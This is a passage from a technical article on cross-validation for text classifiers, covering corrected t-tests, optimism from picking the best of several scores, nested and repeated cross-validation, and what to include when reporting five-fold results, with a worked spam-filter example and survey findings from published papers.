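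Overlap between training sets raises the rate of false winners by a larger factor at these stricter thresholds. With ten folds, the Nadeau–Bengio approximation gives a correlation of 0.1. A plain t-test that should give a false winner 0.45% of the time would do so about 3% of the time, more than six times as often. At the 5% level, the rate would triple to about 15%.

This affects the narrow wins. On SST1, a collection of film-review sentences with five levels of sentiment, the language model LLaMA 2 scored 59.3 and the support vector machine 34.8, and no reasonable correction would change which did better. But the large language models beat the smaller ones, such as RoBERTa and BERT, by only 1.9% on average, and some wins of that size might not be statistically significant under a corrected test.

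A large language model had the highest macro-F1 on 21 of the 22 datasets. Folds from different datasets share no texts unless the collections overlap. Some probably do, since at least five contain film-review sentences and two of those have exactly 10,662 texts each. Even so, a result that holds for news, medical abstracts and film reviews supports a general claim better than a small p-value on any one dataset.

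### Finding the right order without proving it

A corrected t-test avoids naming false winners but also misses most real ones. Eve and colleagues could measure this because they knew which models were better from test sets of hundreds of thousands of examples. For each comparison, they drew 50 study sets and checked how often a single split, or the average of 20 random splits, ranked the better model first. For the image networks, they also ran the corrected t-test on the 20 splits.

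| Better model, weaker model | Training examples | True gap in accuracy | Right order from one split | Right order from 20 splits | Corrected test significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 (images) | 240 | 0.9 points | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 (images) | 240 | 3.4 points | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 (images) | 640 | 4.0 points | 76% | 100% | 32% |
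| BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (reviews) | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 68% | 78% | not tested |
| BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (reviews) | 3,000 | 0.6 points | 24% | 56% | not tested |

In the second row, 20 splits gave the right order in all 50 study sets, but the corrected test never found a significant difference. Of the 14 image comparisons with a real difference, nine had no significant result at 20 splits in any study set. When Eve and colleagues compared a network with itself, the test wrongly found a significant difference less than 3% of the time on average, below the nominal 5%.

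Adding more splits doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected t levels off at twice the mean difference divided by the SD of the differences. Only more labelled data or a more consistent difference can raise that limit. With a few hundred texts, the corrected test will therefore probably be non-significant whether or not the classifiers differ. The fold means still give the best guess at which classifier is better.

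Which classifier scores better can also depend on the amount of training data. DenseNet121 was significantly better than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images and significantly worse with 240. Five-fold cross-validation trains each classifier on four fifths of the dataset, so if two learning curves cross between that size and the full size, the classifier with the better fold scores may be the worse choice for the full dataset.

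#### The model that sometimes fails

In the last row of the table, BERT had the higher mean accuracy, but a single split wrongly ranked XLM-RoBERTa first in roughly 70% to 85% of study sets, even with a larger test set.

The reason is that an occasional failed run lowers XLM-RoBERTa's average. Suppose that BERT always reaches 60%, while XLM-RoBERTa reaches 61% nine times out of ten and 45% the tenth time. XLM-RoBERTa wins 90% of single comparisons, but its mean is only 59.4%, below BERT's. A larger test set makes a single comparison more precise but no more likely to include a failed run. In the real experiment, BERT came first in at most 18% of the single splits with extra test data.

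Averaging over splits includes the failed runs in the score. BERT correctly came first in 30% of study sets with five splits and in 56% with 20. The rise from 24% to 56% is statistically significant, but the order was still often wrong with 20 splits because the gap was about half a point and the number of failed runs varied between study sets.

XLM-RoBERTa is the better choice here when someone can check the finished model on a test set and retrain it if it has failed. BERT is better for a system that retrains itself every night without supervision. The fold mean is the score to compare for an unsupervised system, while the individual fold scores help when someone can retrain the model, because they show when a training run has failed.

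### The best of several scores

Choosing the classifier with the best score also biases its reported score upward. Suppose an author tries ten versions of the spam filter, all with a true accuracy of 88%. Their fold means will differ by chance, and the author will report the highest. If the ten scores are independent, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The standard deviation on 500 messages is 1.45 points, so the reported accuracy would average about 90.2%.

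The ten versions are tested on the same messages, so their scores rise and fall together and the optimism is smaller. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the optimism halves to 1.1 points. It is much larger for rare classes. A detector with a recall of 68% on 25 jailbreak attempts has sampling noise of about 9 points, so the best of ten equally good detectors would appear 7 points better than it is, even with the same correlation. Trying ten prompts on a large language model and reporting the best score inflates the result in the same way, although it involves no training.

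Roth measured this on tabular datasets. One experiment used 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. Picking the best of ten by its score on the test data raised ROC-AUC by an average of 0.040 over picking one at random, and raised it in 92% of the datasets. The average gain was 0.022 when picking from five and 0.044 when picking from all 19. In another experiment, reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.045.

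Both effects shrink as datasets grow. Roth took samples of different sizes from the larger datasets and repeated the measurements:

| Rows | Gain from the best configuration | Gain from the best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The gain from the best configuration levels off because some configurations really are better, and model selection is meant to find them. Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of this gain at around 2,000 rows and 10% at 10,000. This assumes that the gain from seeds is pure noise and that the gain from configurations includes the same amount of noise.

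The 0.045 gain from taking the best of ten seeds may include something besides the randomness of training, such as a different split of the data for each seed. A gain that large would require scores to vary between seeds with an SD of about 0.029. In a separate check, Roth found a median SD of 0.0027 for random forests and exactly zero for logistic regression. A second seed experiment, on 1,965 datasets, gave a gain of only 0.016 for random forests with ten seeds. The sudden fall between 2,000 and 5,000 rows is also steeper than shrinking noise would explain, and the two largest sizes come from a smaller group of datasets.

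In Zhang and Wallace's repeated runs on customer reviews, the best run was 0.6 points above the average, so an author who published only that run would have gained that much from luck alone. A gain this small can decide a close comparison. In Roth's corpus, changing the seed reversed the ranking of logistic regression and a random forest 10.4% of the time.

Researchers often select among results without realizing it. Many fine-tuning scripts save the model from the epoch, or pass through the training data, that scored best on the held-out fold. Roth found that using the test score to decide when to stop training raised ROC-AUC by 0.008 on average. Choosing a metric after seeing the results is similar. Roth compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets using six common metrics, and in 31% of cases the better classifier depended on the metric.

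Atia and colleagues also picked RoBERTa over the smaller DistilBERT, and logistic regression over two other word-count classifiers, by their scores on 281 validation messages that later made up 18% of the cross-validation data. The effect is probably small, and it favours both chosen classifiers, but it is one more reason not to rely on the exact size of the 4.4-point gap.

### Nested cross-validation

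The remedy is to keep the texts that choose a setting separate from the texts that score it. Nested cross-validation does this with one cross-validation inside another. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of estimating a margin of error.) Suppose that the author of the spam filter wants to try ten settings for how strongly to shrink the coefficients:

1. Divide the 500 messages into five outer folds and set the first aside.
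2. Divide the other 400 into five inner folds of 80. For each of the ten settings, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on these 400 messages.
3. Take the setting with the highest inner mean and train a model with it on all 400 messages.
4. Score that model once on the 100 messages in the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

The inner means in step 2 tend to be too high for the winning setting, so the author should not report them. The outer scores don't have this bias because the outer messages weren't used to choose the setting. To get a model for actual use, the author repeats steps 2 and 3 on all 500 messages.

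The outer mean estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure of searching these ten settings and training with the best one, not of any one setting. The result is therefore still valid if the best setting differs between the five rounds.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is that it needs more computation. With ten settings, ordinary cross-validation takes 50 training runs and the nested version takes 255, or 306 with the final model. That is trivial for a logistic regression but often too much for a fine-tuned language model. For their neural networks, Eve and colleagues used a form that needs less computation. In each split, they trained on 60% of the study set, used another 20% to choose the best epoch, and scored the chosen model on the remaining 20%.

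Roth credits Varma and Simon (2006) with showing that unbiased estimates require nested cross-validation, and Cawley and Talbot (2010) with showing that searching a grid of settings overfits the score used to choose among them.

Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made in its inner loop. If an author runs it on seven classifiers and reports the best outer mean, that score is optimistic again. To avoid this, the author can include the choice of classifier in the inner loop or score the winner on a test set that was not used to choose it.

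### Tuning as part of the procedure

With 400 messages, the search will sometimes pick a poor setting because it scored well on the inner folds by chance, and the final model will be worse than it could have been. Eve and colleagues argue that this overfitting is part of the procedure's performance rather than a bias, and that researchers shouldn't try to remove it, provided that everything the search uses comes from the training part of each split.

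The outer score is the right number for comparing methods that need tuning because it includes the performance lost to imperfectly chosen settings. Anyone who adopts a method will also have to choose its settings from limited data and will make the same kind of mistake. An estimate that corrected for those mistakes would apply only to a user who already knew the best settings.

On this view, comparing classifiers also means comparing how many settings were tried for each. Cunha and colleagues tried ten values of the main setting for support vector machines, four for logistic regression, and four combinations of text length and batch size for the smaller language models. They used fixed settings for the large ones because searching would have taken too long. Their results therefore compare procedures with different amounts of tuning, and are weaker evidence of how the classifiers would rank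 if each had its best possible settings.

### Settings that depend on the shuffle

Moss, Leslie and Rayson (2018), in *Using J-K-fold Cross Validation to Reduce Variance When Tuning NLP Models*, studied how much a tuned setting depends on the random assignment to folds. They trained a random forest to separate positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 reviews from a collection of 50,000. The tuned setting was the share of word features that the forest considers at each step, with 50 candidate values from 0.01 to 0.5. They selected a value by five-fold cross-validation 1,000 times, reshuffling the same reviews each time, and measured the true accuracy of each choice on the other 49,000.

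The chosen value ranged from 0.03 to 0.4, nearly the whole grid, and the accuracy of the resulting models ranged from about 71% to 73.5%. Two researchers with the same reviews and code could therefore have published different settings, and models whose accuracy differed by more than two percentage points.

Moss and colleagues proposed J-K-fold cross-validation, which runs K-fold cross-validation J times with new shuffles, averages the J results for each setting and chooses the setting with the best average. Researchers had used repeated cross-validation before, but mostly to steady the score of a model they had already chosen. With ten repetitions of five folds, the SD of the chosen value fell from 0.043 to 0.022, and the worst of the 1,000 tuned models improved from 71.3% to 72.1%.

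They also recommended using extra computation to add shuffles before adding folds. Four runs of five-fold cross-validation take the same 20 training runs per setting as one run with 20 folds, but they gave a steadier estimate of the tuned model's accuracy, with an SD of 0.37 points against 0.48. Using fewer folds underestimates accuracy more, but this doesn't change which setting scores best if it lowers all their scores about equally.

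Repeating cross-validation helped more on some tasks than on others. For a logistic regression that labelled parts of speech, even the worst shuffle lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points. For a neural network that judged the sentiment of tweets, one run of ten-fold cross-validation chose network sizes almost evenly between 30 and 90 units, while eight runs of five-fold cross-validation chose 70 most of the time. The accuracy of the tuned network varied little between shuffles, so many of these sizes were probably about equally good, as is often the case when the chosen setting is unstable.

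Repeating cross-validation makes the choice more stable, but it doesn't make the 1,000 reviews more representative. At 72% accuracy, a sample of that size has sampling noise of about 1.4 points, twice the 0.7 points that Moss and colleagues found between shuffles. The winning setting's average score is also still optimistic because it is the best of 50, so the repeated runs belong in the inner loop of a nested cross-validation. For the spam filter with ten settings, four shuffles in every inner loop would raise the number of training runs from 255 to 1,005.

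## How to report a five-fold result

Suppose a results table gives the spam classifier's accuracy as "88.0 ± 3.5" and doesn't explain the 3.5. Readers could take it for at least four different things:

| If the 3.5 is | It describes | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the fold SD | how far the score on one fold of 100 messages tends to be from the average | not given; 85.2–90.8% from the 500 individual errors, 81.4–94.6% with the Nadeau–Bengio correction |
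| a standard error | how far the 88.0 tends to be from the true value | 81.1–94.9% |
| half of a 95% interval | the range of plausible true values | 84.5–91.5% |
| the SD of several reshuffled runs | how much a new shuffle changes the average | not given |

Whether the new filter is better than an older one known to get 83% of such messages right depends on what the 3.5 is. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the new filter is clearly better. If it is a standard error, the two filters could be equally good. If it is the standard deviation across the folds, the answer depends on how the reader turns it into an interval.

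Readers can't tell from the size of a ± figure whether it is a fold SD or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. For a stable classifier tested with five folds, the half-width is 1.96/√5, or 0.88, times the expected fold SD, so the two are nearly equal. Conventions also differ. The scikit-learn guide prints an SD, while *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars* reports that the error bars in AI companies' charts are almost always standard errors.

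This ambiguity is common in published papers. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. Of these, 21.7% gave a plus-or-minus figure without making clear what it meant, and another 39.1% gave no measure of uncertainty. Of 21 papers that reported a standard deviation, 81% didn't explain how it was calculated.

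### What to include

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| All five scores | They can calculate any spread they prefer, spot a failed training run and compare another classifier fold by fold |
| The number of texts of each class in every fold | With five positives in a fold, recall can only move in steps of 20 points |
| The way of drawing the folds: stratified or not, grouped by what, and the random seed | It shows whether one author's texts could be in both training and test data, and lets others recreate the folds |
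| Every step fitted inside the rounds, and any step fitted on all the data | A step that used the held-out labels can inflate all five scores |
| Right and wrong predictions for each class, added up over the folds | Pooled F1 and most other scores follow from these counts, for any class share |
| The spread, labelled "fold SD", with the divisor | The same five scores give 3.5 or, with NumPy's default, 3.2 |
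| An interval, with its method and target | The target may be the fold models, the learning procedure or the final model |
| The accuracy of always choosing the commonest class | 95% accuracy is worthless if 95% of the texts are ordinary |
| The number of models, settings, prompts and seeds tried | The best of ten equal classifiers looks better than it is |

Authors tend to leave out preprocessing steps they consider routine. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that such a step can leave the overall score almost unchanged but shift the scores of individual classes considerably. It recommends trying at least two reasonable versions of every undocumented step and comparing the results class by class. For a prompt-injection detector, cutting messages off after 500 words could be such a step, because it would hardly affect ordinary messages but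 would remove any attack hidden at the end of a long one.

The interval has to be calculated from units that are independent. Reinke and colleagues calculated intervals for two surgical video tasks, first by resampling single frames and then by resampling whole videos and frames within them. On one task, with 2,231 frames from ten videos, the second method made the intervals for the main score 2.3 times wider. On the other, with 3,946 frames from 45 videos over five folds, it made the interval for one accuracy measure 7.2 times wider. An author whose dataset contains messages from a few dozen conversations should likewise resample conversations.

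The count of settings should also include those tried for the competing classifiers. The minimum standard in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, includes the number of runs, the seeds and a tuning procedure that authors apply to both the baselines and their own method.

### The spam example rewritten

With some invented details about the method, the "88.0 ± 3.5" could become this paragraph:

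> The classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. In five-fold cross-validation on 500 messages, half of them spam, it labelled 440 correctly (88.0%). The standard deviation across folds, calculated by dividing by four, was 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the average accuracy of the five fold models is 85.2–90.8%, calculated from the 500 individual errors, assuming independent messages. Labelling every message as spam would score 50%. The folds are stratified (seed 7) and contain no near-duplicates, but one sender's messages can appear in several folds. Each round rebuilt the vocabulary and word weights from its 400 training messages and chose the regularisation strength from ten values by five-fold cross-validation within those messages. The authors tried no other models or features. The final model, trained on all 500 messages, was tested on 200 held-out messages, half of them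 spam, and labelled 178 correctly (89.0%; 95% interval 84–93%).

The matching table gives the counts:

| | Spam found | Ordinary messages flagged | Accuracy | F1 for spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 88% | 0.875 |
| Fold 2 | 44 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 91% | 0.907 |
| Fold 3 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% | 0.842 |
| Fold 4 | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 92% | 0.918 |
| Fold 5 | 39 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 84% | 0.830 |
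| All folds, pooled | 210 of 250 (79–88%) | 20 of 250 (5–12%) | 88.0% (85.2–90.8%) | 0.875 |
| Held-out test set, final model | 86 of 100 (78–91%) | 8 of 100 (4–15%) | 89.0% (84–93%) | 0.887 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Readers can also calculate scores that the authors left out. For example, the Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.76 for the pooled folds. Liu and colleagues recommend this score for imbalanced data because it uses all four counts.

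In a short paper, most of this can go in an appendix. The results table can give "88.0 (fold SD 3.5)", which takes hardly more space than the original.

### A test result beside the folds

The cross-validation and test results need the same metric, averaged across classes in the same way. A macro-F1 from the folds and an F1 weighted by class size from the test set can differ even if the classifier behaves identically on both. The report also needs to give the class shares, because F1 depends on them. If only a fifth of the test messages were spam, the final model's F1 for spam would be 0.79 instead of 0.89, with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

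The test score also needs its own interval, because the one from the folds describes other models.

An author can fairly write that the two scores are consistent, but not that cross-validation confirms that the model generalises, since all 700 messages may come from the same few inboxes. The 92 experts who worked with Reinke and colleagues advise authors to use cross-validation to show how much estimates vary, but not as a substitute for an independent test set.

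### Where the advice differs

Roth recommends 1.96 times the undivided fold SD as an interval. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, call an SD across folds a biased estimator unsuitable for statistical inference. The fold SD describes the five scores, so an author who prints all five hardly needs it. A claim about the precision of the 88.0 needs an interval.

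Eve and colleagues advise splitting repeatedly. However, O'Connell and Speiser's results suggest that repeating a five-fold run adds little precision for a stable classifier. Repetition is more useful for tuning and for fine-tuned models that change from run to run.

Using ten folds instead of five doubles the number of training runs. The smaller bias justifies the extra runs only when the learning curve is still steep, as it often is for rare classes. Researchers should choose the number of folds before seeing any scores, because picking the number that gives the best result is another form of selection.

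| Purpose | If training is cheap | If training is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how well a learning procedure works | 25 random splits, each testing on 10%, with the corrected t interval | One five-fold run with a new seed in each round, and an interval from the individual errors |
| Choose settings | Several reshuffled five-fold runs per setting, inside nested cross-validation | One five-fold run for each of a few settings, then a separate test set |
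| Compare two classifiers | 20 or more random splits, the same for both, with a corrected t-test | The same five folds for both, with the five differences and the number of texts that only one got right |
| Vouch for one finished model | A held-out test set, plus retraining with several seeds | A held-out test set |
| Evaluate a fixed prompt | One pass over all the texts, without folds | The same |

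If one fine-tuning run takes 20 minutes, five runs take less than two hours, and 25 runs take more than eight. Authors can save some of that time when choosing settings by racing, an older method that Eve and colleagues mention. In racing, researchers stop cross-validating a candidate once it is almost certainly worse than a rival.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. Language-processing conferences use a similar checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the service that reviews their submissions.

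| Item | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the ± | SD or standard error, the source of the variation, the method and the assumptions | Error bars, and whether a score is a single run, an average or the best of several |
| Data splits | Yes | Yes, with the number of examples in each |
| Preprocessing | Only under general training details | Yes |
| Settings tried | How the authors chose them, and whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments | The results of the whole search, including attempts that didn't help |
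| Counts by class, majority-class baseline | No | No |

Neither list has an item on cross-validation, so authors can satisfy both without stating how they grouped the folds or which steps they fitted inside them. ACL Rolling Review also asks for the same model's validation and test scores. The mean score across folds doesn't meet that request because it comes from five other models. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* had an item on the exact number of training and evaluation runs, which the current list lacks.

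NeurIPS lets authors answer "No" to its checklist question on error bars if they justify it. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "No", and its justification mentions both averages over three seeds and the best results across those seeds, so it's unclear which the table contains. A "Yes" can be just as vague. *Fractal Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports standard deviations "where repeated runs, folds, or seeds are used", but runs, folds and seeds give three different kinds of spread.

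Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, objects to the growth of these lists. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), Recht criticises the detailed error-bar guidelines that NeurIPS added in 2024. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues that the only mandate should be stronger norms of openness in code, data and models.

Publishing the predictions and code would make a five-fold result much easier to check. A file with the 500 held-out predictions, their true labels and fold numbers lets anyone calculate nearly every figure in the reporting list, and the code shows what the authors fitted in each round. But neither shows how many settings the authors tried and discarded. Some texts, such as medical students' conversations, are too private to publish, though authors can usually still print the counts.

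### What papers report

Recent surveys cover medical imaging and methods for rare classes, not text classification specifically. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers (on outlining structures in images) ran a significance test. Over half reported no uncertainty. Only five papers gave an SD for an independent test set, and the other SDs came from folds, different training configurations or an unclear method.

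They also estimated the probability that the runner-up was really as good as the winner. It was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers that had enough information. The calculation depends on how often both models were right on the same image. Papers rarely publish this, so the researchers assumed a value based on other datasets, though varying it didn't change their conclusion.

Reinke and colleagues screened 89 surgical papers from MICCAI 2025 with a simpler protocol to look for progress. They found no systematic improvement, and the share of papers that did not make clear whether the test set was untouched rose from 37% to 74%.

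The trend is better in research on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Among the 71 studies that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews, the share without a significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. But only 24 of the 71 give standard deviations and 27 release code, while 42 print the best score in bold. Many also ran their tests on the same folds they had used to choose settings.

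Missing intervals also cause problems for later researchers. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares a new kind of model with the classifiers in 24 papers from language-processing conferences. Those papers' scores were published without intervals, so it had to treat the scores as exact in some of its tests. For 15 test sets, the original scores and the new model's scores came from different texts, and it had to assume that both had the same sampling variance.
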